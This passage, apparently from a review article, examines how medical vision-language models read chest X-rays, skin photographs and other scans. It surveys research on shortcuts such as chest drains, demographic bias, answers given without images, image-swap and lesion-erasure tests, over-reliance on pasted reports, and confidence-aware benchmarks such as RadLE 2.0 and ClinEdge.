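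Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match X-rays with text, as the image encoders of multimodal language models usually are. Five recognised collapsed lungs better in patients with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had shown no ability to recognise collapsed lungs in another dataset, so its performance could not fall much further in patients without drains. Larger collapses among the patients with drains may account for part of the difference here too.

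Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) later studied MedCLIP, one of the six models, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained new classifiers on the output of its image encoder to detect a collapsed lung, and found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This small gap is compatible with heavy reliance on drains, though it seems to suggest otherwise, because the team also divided the films without a collapsed lung by drain. When every film in a group shows a drain, the drain cannot help to rank them. The drain labels were also unreliable, as the software had missed a drain on three of five films the team inspected.

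Multimodal models that answer in words are harder to examine. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models yes-or-no questions about X-rays from ChestX-ray14. Of 432 collapsed lungs, an earlier version of MedGemma detected 38%, and Lingshu, a medical version of the general model Qwen2.5-VL, detected 67%. Qwen2.5-VL detected none, although it recognised 40% of the X-rays labelled "infiltration". A score averaged over all findings would not show that a model had missed every case of one of them.

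Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier to tell films with a collapsed lung from those without, using each model's internal state just before it answered. The classifier's AUC was 0.786 for Lingshu and 0.819 for MedGemma. When only patients without drains counted as positive, the AUCs fell to 0.598 and 0.631. Much of the signal the classifiers picked up may therefore have come from drains rather than collapsed lungs.

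The drain-free group contained only 92 films, and a model had sorted them, so Kale and Bajwa put more weight on a second dataset in which radiologists had outlined each collapse. The AUCs on that dataset were 0.851 and 0.891, which shows that the signal is not confined to lungs that have already re-expanded. The signal could still come from drains, because a film can show both a collapsed lung and the tube treating it.

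The patient's position may be another shortcut. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, researchers replaced each film with another patient's and checked whether the answer suited the new film. In the four systems that used the image, the sum of sensitivity and specificity was 23 to 42 points above the 100% expected from guessing. The excess fell to 16 to 34 points when both replacement films had the same view as the original, from the front or from the back. Patients too ill to stand usually have their X-rays taken from the front, so the view is a clue to illness. Some answers may have relied on that clue, though the matched questions may also have been harder.

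Models for microscope slides show a similar weakness. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports that de Jong and colleagues tested ten pretrained pathology models and found that all of them strongly represented the medical centre a slide came from, and that their errors were linked to that centre.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that a classifier can recover the site where a brain scan was taken from a network's output, even before the network has had any pretraining. Finding a trace of the hospital in a model therefore doesn't prove that training put it there, or that the model's answers depend on it. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) accordingly measures how much scanner information a model retains separately from how well it performs when each scanner in turn is left out of the training data.

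All the chest X-ray models described here are open, so researchers can inspect their internals. The results don't necessarily apply to the larger commercial models that most patients and doctors use.

### Patient groups

Networks can also detect characteristics of patients that doctors cannot find in the image. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on. The obvious explanations, body mass index and disease, did not account for this performance. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases with at most 0.61.

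The team also trained a network only to detect disease, froze it, and added a new final layer to predict race. This reached 0.86, so the features the network used to detect disease also contained information about race. This doesn't show that the network used race in its diagnoses. *Reading Race* warns that if a model did use race, and made more mistakes with Black patients as a result, a radiologist checking its work could not tell from the films.

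*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared pretrained models with board-certified radiologists on five chest X-ray datasets. The models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than the radiologists did, and the rates were higher still for patients in more than one of these groups, such as Black women. Underdiagnosis, in which a sick patient gets a negative result, may delay treatment. Sourget and colleagues found gaps mainly between age groups, with smaller ones by sex and race. Their estimates for Asian patients varied widely because the test set contained few Asian patients with each disease.

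Kale and Bajwa, by contrast, found no significant gap by sex or age. They gave every group the same mix of findings and the same share of positive films, which earlier audits often did not do. Their design could reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points. They did not examine race.

An audit that matches patient groups shows whether a model treats similar cases alike, but the groups are not matched in a real clinic. If older patients more often have the kind of disease a model misses, they will receive more wrong answers even from a model that passes the matched audit.

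### When a correlate is legitimate evidence

A model that estimates a patient's age from the film and adjusts its answer is doing something a doctor would do, because age is evidence, like the rest of the patient's history. DeGrave concedes in the Allen School's article that inferring COVID-19 from old age is "not wrong per se", only unexpected and hidden from the physician.

A feature counts as evidence rather than a shortcut only if it is linked to the disease in the same way among the patients the model will be used on, at the moment when someone has to decide. The same test applied to the text odds. In the table, 20% of patients with a collapsed lung had no drain, compared with 98% of the other patients. The likelihood ratio for a missing drain is 0.20/0.98, or about one-fifth, so a model that has correctly learned this ratio divides the odds of a collapsed lung by about five whenever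 it finds no drain.

New arrivals in an emergency department don't have a chest drain yet, so a missing drain has a true likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds of a collapsed lung. Suppose everything else about a patient favours a collapsed lung by 3 to 1. The model still divides those odds by five because there is no drain, which gives 0.6 to 1, and outputs "no". Zech and colleagues warned of this error in 2018.

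Age usually passes this test, because a disease that is more common at 70 than at 20 in the training data tends to be more common at 70 in the clinic too.

Some features predict disease and still mislead the doctor. Where dermatologists mark suspicious moles before photographing them, ink predicts melanoma. But a model that relies on the ink is repeating the dermatologist's own suspicion, which the dermatologist may mistake for a second opinion. A written note can have the same effect. *UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how models given both an eye photograph and a note can take the diagnosis from words such as "suspected glaucoma". So a feature should also add information that the doctor has not already taken into account.

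Researchers can compare patients who share the feature, such as only those whose films show no drain, those imaged on one scanner, or those in their seventies. A model that has learned the disease will still separate the sick from the healthy within such a group. The drain rule scores 50% both on films with drains and on films without. Testing at a new hospital can't replace this comparison, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view even at unfamiliar hospitals, and hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains.

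All these comparisons rely on the labels being accurate. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group for years, a model trained on their reports will predict it too rarely in that group, and a test scored against similar reports will not reveal the error.

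## Answers drawn from the question instead of the image

A model may answer from the question alone, because the wording often makes one answer more likely than the others. This differs from relying on a chest drain or a scanner's marker, where the model still uses the image. In the clearest cases, a model describes an image when none was provided.

### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that each refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models without any image. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The team calls such an answer a mirage. GPT-5 wrote a formal report of a normal chest X-ray that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke in the left half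 of a brain scan it had not been given. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The exact rate depends on the scoring. GPT-5 judged the answers and flagged any that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. All other answers counted as mirages, so a one-word answer would count too.

The mirage rate also depends on the prompt. Evaluations often instruct models to base every statement on the visual evidence. When the team added this instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time, perhaps because it implies that there is some evidence to look at. The companies' own apps detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding a line stating that one file was attached largely removed this advantage. Hospital software that adds such a line automatically could trigger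 mirages whenever an upload fails.

The invented images also tend to show serious disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, including a chest X-ray, a heart tracing and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common single results, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them overall. Frequent answers included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The team told the model that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which pushes a model to name something. A patient whose photograph fails to upload may well word their question similarly.

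### Why training permits this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train the models. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average penalty is

extra penalty = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

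where H measures how uncertain the answer remains, given what is in the brackets. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the training data, ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, it costs only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less training does to discourage a model from ignoring images.

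Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the image that usually goes with the question. People tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the answers lean towards disease. This last step is an assumption about how models answer without the right image, though it fits the results from Gemini 3 Pro.

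The team also tested ten open models on blank images and on images unrelated to the question. Before any retraining, the models answered between 45% and 88% of these questions as if they had the right image.

### Benchmark scores without images

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without seeing the image. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six image benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, with medical benchmarks at the upper end of that range. On a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without them. The questions offer up to five options, and random guessing would score far less than 44%.

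The percentage of accuracy a model keeps without images is less impressive on a yes-or-no test, such as the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scores 80% with images could score about 50% by guessing at random, and so keep more than 60% of its accuracy. Some of the other questions come with a written case history, from which a doctor could also make a reasonable guess without the image.

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 of the questions without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

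The human readers in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) were three residents who read 200 cases, and the best of them scored 77.3%. They were still training in radiology, so calling them "radiologists" is generous, but a model with no access to the X-rays still should not have beaten them.

The way Pal and colleagues built the benchmark suggests how a model could answer its questions without using the images. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the wrong options from radiologists' reports, without access to the films. A program that writes hundreds of thousands of questions is likely to repeat patterns, such as wording true options differently from false ones, and another language model can learn those patterns. Radiologists checked samples for clinical quality and agreement with the films, but a question can pass both checks and still give away its answer.

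Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the images. Accuracy fell on all three when they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic test, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five.

Their explanation is that the two prompts lead to different ways of answering. A model told to guess relies on explicit clues in the question, such as symptoms, and on which answers are common. A model that proceeds as if the image were there gives the kind of answer that usually follows such a question, so it can also exploit patterns from similar tests, including ones that no person has noticed. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which fits this explanation. But the team inferred this from scores and did not examine the model's internals. The guessing prompt also asked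 for a reason, so the prompts differed in more than one way.

Researchers building benchmarks often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess the answers without it. If the explanation is right, this method would miss some of those questions.

### Swapping the X-ray

These results may reveal weak benchmarks but little about how models treat images they do receive. A medical student who can guess well when an exam's pictures are missing will still look at them when they are there. GPT-5.1 gained more than 17 points on the microscopy test when it received the images, so it made some use of them. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a model's output alone doesn't reveal whether it ignored an image it received.

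An image swap test addresses the objection by keeping the question fixed and changing the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* applied this test to eight open-weight systems. Five were multimodal models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the X-ray. Most of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions asked whether a named finding was present, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

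In a same-label swap, the researchers replaced the film with another patient's film that had the same label for the finding, so a correct answer should stay the same. In an opposite-label swap, the new film had the opposite label, so a correct answer should change. The swap specificity premium is the percentage of originally correct answers that changed under the opposite-label swap, minus the percentage that changed under the same-label swap. A model that reads every film correctly scores 100. A model scores 0 if it ignores the film or changes its answer equally often under both swaps.

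Google's Gemma-4-26B kept 77.7% of its correct answers under the same-label swap, so it changed 22.3%. Under the opposite-label swap it changed 53.6%. Simple subtraction gives

53.6 − (100 − 77.7) = 31.3

The published premium is 30.9. Gemma declined to answer questions about some of the altered films, so the 77.7% is based on 1,189 questions and the 53.6% on 1,200. The premium uses only the 1,180 questions that count towards both.

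This premium is the amount by which sensitivity plus specificity exceeds 100%, so Gemma's 30.9 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65% on questions it had answered correctly the first time.

| System | Kept after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (film only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
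| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4 changed about as many answers when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed, so its answers did not follow the finding.

The objection therefore fails for these two models, which received the films but made no measurable use of the relevant evidence. It is partly right for Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen, which did use the films. However, when the new film had the opposite label, these three models kept about half of their correct answers, even though those answers were wrong according to the new label.

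The kept answers did not necessarily come from the question, because the classifier never receives the wording and still kept about 40% of its correct answers. Some of the answers that the language models kept are probably misreadings of the new film. Other medical models have made cruder errors of this kind. In *Medical-Checklist*, Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) tested four older models, which often failed to choose the correct caption over one in which a random medical term replaced the correct term.

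Comparison with a language model that never receives the film is a better measure of what the film contributes. The larger MedGemma-27B, given only the questions, scored 55.3% on the full set, ahead of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On the 1,976 questions that can't be answered without the film, the three models that used the films beat it in balanced accuracy by only 10.4 points for Gemma, 7.7 for Qwen and 4.6 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

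Removing the film was less informative. When the researchers replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat, Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Gemma usually declined to answer when shown the cat, on the grounds that there was no chest. Accuracy in such a test depends on how many of the correct answers are "No", which is a reason for caution about any figure for accuracy retained without images.

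The researchers also placed a black rectangle over the part of the film where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of these three models' correct answers. The same rectangle in a corner changed 3% to 10%, so the marked region clearly mattered. The many unchanged answers are weak evidence that the models ignored the image, because radiologists also kept most of their correct answers on a subset of the same films. One changed 38% and another only 13%, since much of the evidence often lies outside the rectangle.

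Radiologists were still more accurate. Two of them read 200 films, half with the finding in question and half without, and scored 86% and 82%. The eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The gap was mostly in specificity. The systems that used the film reported the finding on 40% to 49% of the films without it. The radiologists had sharper images, 512 pixels across compared with 224 for the systems. On a separate set of 80 films that all showed the finding, LLaVA-Med, which always answered "Yes", scored 100% and beat all three radiologists who took part.

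None of the eight systems was a closed commercial model, so the results don't show how often GPT-6, Claude or Gemini would keep an answer when the film changes. The researchers left such models out because they wanted the models' word probabilities and full control over the settings. The film swaps need only the models' answers, so anyone who can query a closed model could run them.

### Erasing the lesion

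Another patient's film differs from the original in many ways besides the finding, such as the tubes, the view and other diseases. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) makes a closer comparison by replacing each image with one that looks similar but has a different correct answer. It also cuts images into small squares and shuffles the squares, which preserves the texture but destroys the anatomy.

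In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to paint plausible tissue over only the lesions in 219 images, including colonoscopy pictures, breast ultrasounds and brain scans. As a control, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image. A model that reacts only to signs of editing would treat both versions alike.

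The nine models tested, all closed, included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images that contained a lesion. After the lesion was gone, they still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 41%.

The question alone did not produce these answers. When the team sent a plain grey picture with the same questions, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better image. The models must therefore have responded to something in the erased images, such as the surrounding tissue, an instrument, traces of the editing or remains of the lesion. The grey-picture result does not necessarily show progress since the mirages of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, because those models were tested with no image at all, and the instructions in this study explicitly offered the option of asking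 for a better one.

Traces of the lesion left in the erased images explain some of the models' positive reports. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited, and the specialist still saw the finding in 16. In the other 20, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time. With so few images, the true rate could be between about 32% and 56%, and more radiologists have yet to read the set.

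Doctors don't send edited images, so the team also tested the models on 103 pairs of unedited frames. Each pair came from a single colonoscopy video, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. Gemini 4 Argon passed on 68% of the frames with a polyp, counting a request for a better picture as a pass, and either answered "absent" or referred the case on 79% of the frames without one. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 64% and 68%. Both models clearly respond to polyps but still make many mistakes when the two pictures come from the same patient and the question never changes.

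### When a report comes with the image

In a hospital, the text given to a model usually includes more than a question. A doctor may paste in the patient's history or an earlier report, or software may add them automatically. If that text is wrong and conflicts with the image, the model's answer may follow either one.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with text from the patient's record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 83%. When the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5 fell to 18% and Gemini to 17%. When they replaced the X-ray and kept the original text, both still scored 82%.

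With only two possible answers, a model that always followed the text would score 83% with the right text and 17% with the opposite text. Both models scored almost exactly that, and both also scored 83% with the text and no X-ray.

Following the text was reasonable, given how poorly the models read the films. GPT-5 scored 67% with the X-ray alone, so the odds that its reading was right were about 2 to 1. The text was right 83% of the time, which gives odds of about 5 to 1. By the rule for combining evidence given earlier, the odds in a typical conflict should be about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the text. But some films are unmistakable, and on those a good reader would overrule the text. The test is also biased towards the text, because its labels, like CheXpert's, come from radiologists' reports.

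Irrelevant text harmed the strongest models less. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five reports on unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. GPT-5 fell from 86% to 84%, while MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71%.

In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how much including a report in the prompt reduces a model's response to the image. They asked MedGemma-27B 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray, usually with another of the same patient, and asked again. The answer changed in 20.9% of trials without the report and in 4.3% with the original report.

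There was no reason for most of those answers to change, since the replacement image had a different label for the finding in only about a fifth of trials. But in an earlier version of the test with a slightly different prompt, and with the report present, answers changed no more often when the finding had appeared or disappeared (4.3% of trials) than when its label was the same (4.8%).

The sentences about the finding seem to matter most. In a smaller version of the test, with one question per X-ray, the answer changed in 1.4% of cases with the full report and 10.3% with no report. When the researchers deleted only the sentences that mentioned the finding, the answer changed in 11.6% of cases. When they rewrote those sentences to state the opposite, only 4.3% of the answers still matched the original label.

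As Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out, a report is an expert's reading of the film, and it may be sensible to defer to an accurate one. Deferring is dangerous when the report is out of date or belongs to someone else. The 70-year-old man's new X-ray might show fluid from heart failure while the pasted report, from an admission last winter, describes pneumonia. Warning the model may not help. When the researchers told MedGemma that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image, its answers changed with the X-ray in 1.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% without the warning.

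## Accuracy and confidence of current models

Between August and November 2025, the best score by a general-purpose model on one test of difficult scans rose from 30% to 51%. To decide which answers to act on, emergency doctors need models not only to be accurate but also to state lower confidence when an answer is likely to be wrong. In tests from 2026, models often failed to lower their stated confidence in such cases.

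### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, describes a test made up of 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Two specialists chose them from cases submitted by radiologists at several institutions. They excluded cases that needed laboratory results or had many plausible diagnoses, so each remaining case had a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The test therefore covers the part of radiology where an image label comes closest to being a diagnosis.

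Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots each named one diagnosis per case. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, the lab gave it the same cases and prompt. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

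| Reader | Score on the 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (August 2025) | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 (August 2025) | 23% |
| Grok-4 (August 2025) | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 1% |

The 51% score comes from a single run through Google's website. Three runs through the programming interface scored 52%, 59% and 60%, so one run can be off by several points.

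The lab reported in its headline that Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken the trainees, but the trainees' score is uncertain. The original paper gives them 45% overall, but 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average about 56%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees. Either way, it scored far below the radiologists.

The prompt instructed the models to output only a diagnosis and expressly ruled out statements of uncertainty, so they had to name a disease even when every candidate had a low probability. GPT-5's 30% accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model could have flagged its wrong answers as uncertain.

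### Points for confidence

RadLE 2.0, a benchmark from July 2026, tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Models can answer "I don't know", and they rate their confidence from 0 to 4, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

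Suppose the 70-year-old man with the cough has heart failure. A model that answers "pneumonia" with top confidence loses 10 points, and a model that answers "I don't know" loses nothing. Over ten cases, the difference can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Here two imaginary models give every diagnosis with top confidence:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
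| Model A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Model B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Model B names fewer correct diagnoses but scores twice as much, because it makes three fewer confident errors.

If an answer given with top confidence has probability p of being right, it earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points. This is positive only when p is above 50%, so a model gains by answering when it is more likely right than wrong, and by declining otherwise. A test that counts only correct answers never penalises a guess. Had GPT-5 given all its answers on the first RadLE with top confidence, its 30% would have earned about −4 points per case under the new rules, less than a model that declined every question.

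The 50% threshold comes from the scoring system and has no medical basis. If a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when p, the probability that its diagnosis is correct, is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

A high score also doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. If lower confidence reduces the possible gain and loss by the same proportion, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores highest at top confidence, averaging 2 points compared with 1 point when the gain and loss are halved. A model could therefore score well by separating its likely errors from its likely successes, even if it claimed near certainty for answers that were right 60% of the time.

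The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the closest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of any model, nearly matching the radiologists, but scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on a third measure, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it refers uncertain cases to a person.

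The open-weight and medical models did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The lab concluded that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

The near tie in accuracy is hard to interpret because Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% to 57% on the first test, while the radiologists scored 83%. Unless Google changed the model between the tests, the gap must have narrowed because of the new cases, the new panel or the new rules. The option to decline may have contributed, since a radiologist who declines a case loses the chance to guess it correctly, while a model that always answers will get some cases right by luck.

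The ranking also predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, two of the models in the test with erased lesions. The lab plans to add newer models and has announced a full paper.

People are overconfident too. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026) reports on an Israeli study in which professionals read difficult X-rays correctly about 37% of the time but remained very confident. It therefore makes sense to compare models with radiologists who answer under the same rules, as RadLE 2.0 does, rather than with an ideal reader.

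### A common emergency

A model's performance on difficult scans chosen by specialists is a poor guide to its performance in everyday work. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 10,675 chest X-rays from a public competition. Radiologists had marked a collapsed lung on 22.3% of them. The models had to answer "1" if a collapse was present or strongly suspected and "0" if it was absent.

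Gemini 2 Pro had the highest accuracy, 79%, but answering "0" (no collapse) every time would have scored 77.7%. Gemini's specificity was 95%, which implies a sensitivity of roughly 23% and a balanced accuracy of about 59%. Even among the largest collapses, the three models found only 19% to 36%.

The paper warns against using these models to rule out a collapsed lung, but suggests that their high specificity could make them useful for confirming one. However, applying Bayes' rule to Gemini 2 Pro's figures shows that only about 57% of its positive answers on these films would be correct. In a hospital where only 2% of films showed a collapse, the share would be about 9%.

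The one-character answer may have made the models miss some collapses by fixing the threshold, the same problem that MedGemma had with yes-or-no questions. The result also seems inconsistent with an earlier and much smaller test cited in the paper, in which ChatGPT found 77% of collapses with a specificity of 89%. Specialised classifiers have performed better than the models in either test. One reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on films from several outside hospitals.

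The test is good evidence that a general model can fail at a common task. But all three models were already old when the researchers tested them in October and November 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### Photographs from real consultations

Public test sets can also make a model look better than it would in a hospital. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three public collections of skin photographs and on records of 5,811 dermatology consultations at Yale. A model got a case right if the reference diagnosis was among its three suggestions. The table shows results for the strongest commercial and open models.

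| Test set | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SCIN (public) | 48.6% | 39.5% |
| DermNet (public) | 42.3% | 26.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (public) | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| Yale, photographs only | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Yale, photographs and referral note | 38.9% | 28.8% |

About 44% of the Yale patients had a severe condition, compared with about 19% in the public collections, and most of the models did worse on severe cases. The Yale photographs also had uneven lighting, cluttered backgrounds and several lesions at once. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. Dermatologists didn't diagnose the same patients from the photographs alone, so nobody knows how many of the missed diagnoses could have been made from them.

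Missing a severe condition matters more than getting its exact name wrong, so Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the models' suggestions were at least of the right severity. GPT-4.1 caught 36% of severe cases from photographs alone, and MedGemma-4B caught 46%. With notes, both caught between 55% and 65%, but still missed more than a third of severe cases.

Some notes improve accuracy because they already suggest the diagnosis. Adding the note raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.1% to 46.6% when the referring doctor had suggested a diagnosis, but only from 23.5% to 32.2% when the note just described the patient.

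Even the smaller gain is a net figure, because the notes also make some correct diagnoses wrong. In 1,000 consultations with purely descriptive notes, GPT-4.1 would diagnose about 235 correctly from the photographs alone. Adding the notes would turn a third of those (about 77) into errors and correct about 164 of the other 765, for a total of 322 correct.

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 180 patients at a German university hospital. Two radiologists picked the most informative image for each patient, so the models did not have to search a full scan. Average accuracy was 10.6% with the image alone and 24.0% when the prompt added the patient's age, sex and main complaint. With these details, the models often justified their answers by the symptoms without referring to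 anything specific in the image.

Doctors normally have notes about the patient, so a test without them understates how often a model would be right in practice. But a score from a test that includes notes isn't evidence that the model read the image.

### Hard cases and answer formats

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven systems 32 difficult cases from real patients, mostly orthopaedic. Each was selected because it contained something that experienced doctors expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. The systems were ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity Sonar 2.0, DeepSeek Vision and Sarvam 105B.

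An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 doctors reviewed the grades. Of the 224 answers, 47 passed. The best systems passed eight cases and the worst five, a difference too small to rank them. All seven systems failed the case of a 73-year-old woman who had fallen on an artificial knee. Given the same X-ray, most reported a fracture beside the implant, but some put it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone.

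The 21% pass rate comes from cases chosen to cause failure, so it is not an error rate for ordinary patients, and no doctors took the test for comparison. The organisers also have a commercial reason to want a test that current systems fail. One of them works for FutrBridge, which handles enquiries about the benchmark, and the organisers may offer AI developers graded tests on the 28 unpublished cases as a service. However, they have published four cases in full and kept links to every conversation. A study at the New York Institute of Technology used a single CT scan, so it can illustrate an error but can't measure how often errors occur.

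ClinEdge is more informative about confidence. The systems did not express doubt, ask for better images or decline to answer in any of the 177 failed answers. Unlike RadLE 2.0, ClinEdge did not offer that option in its prompts, but most patients would not offer it either.

Asking a second chatbot might not expose the error, because most of the systems chose the same wrong option in nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

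Six of the cases appeared twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open question. In 16 of the 42 resulting pairs of answers, the system passed one version and failed the other. On a case about a worn neck, only one system passed the multiple-choice version, but all seven passed the open one. An open answer can mention every reasonable treatment without committing to any. On a case with several leg injuries, four systems passed with the options and only two without them, so the options seem to have worked as hints.

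Sharma and colleagues attribute the 16 reversals to the format. But each system answered each version only once, and some systems gave different answers to an identical question on different days. Part of the 38% is probably ordinary variation between runs, which can't be subtracted without repeated runs.

Exam scores also don't show how often a model would name the right disease in patients. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o correctly answered 59% of 222 image-based questions from a national radiology exam. It scored 23% on the German patients, but the comparison is loose because both the images and the format differed. Some exam questions may not need the image, as the benchmark results without images showed.

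### Models trained for radiology

Models trained mainly on radiology have done much better than general ones on some tests. Mall and colleagues simulated the short-case exam that radiologists take to qualify in the United Kingdom, using 16 papers of 25 X-rays each. Harrison.Rad 1.5, in a version that can also consult the company's other models, passed 10 of the 16. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and two versions of MedGemma passed none. The pass mark averaged about 73 out of 125. Harrison.Rad's median score was 86.5, while GPT-5.4, the best of the others, had a median of 44.

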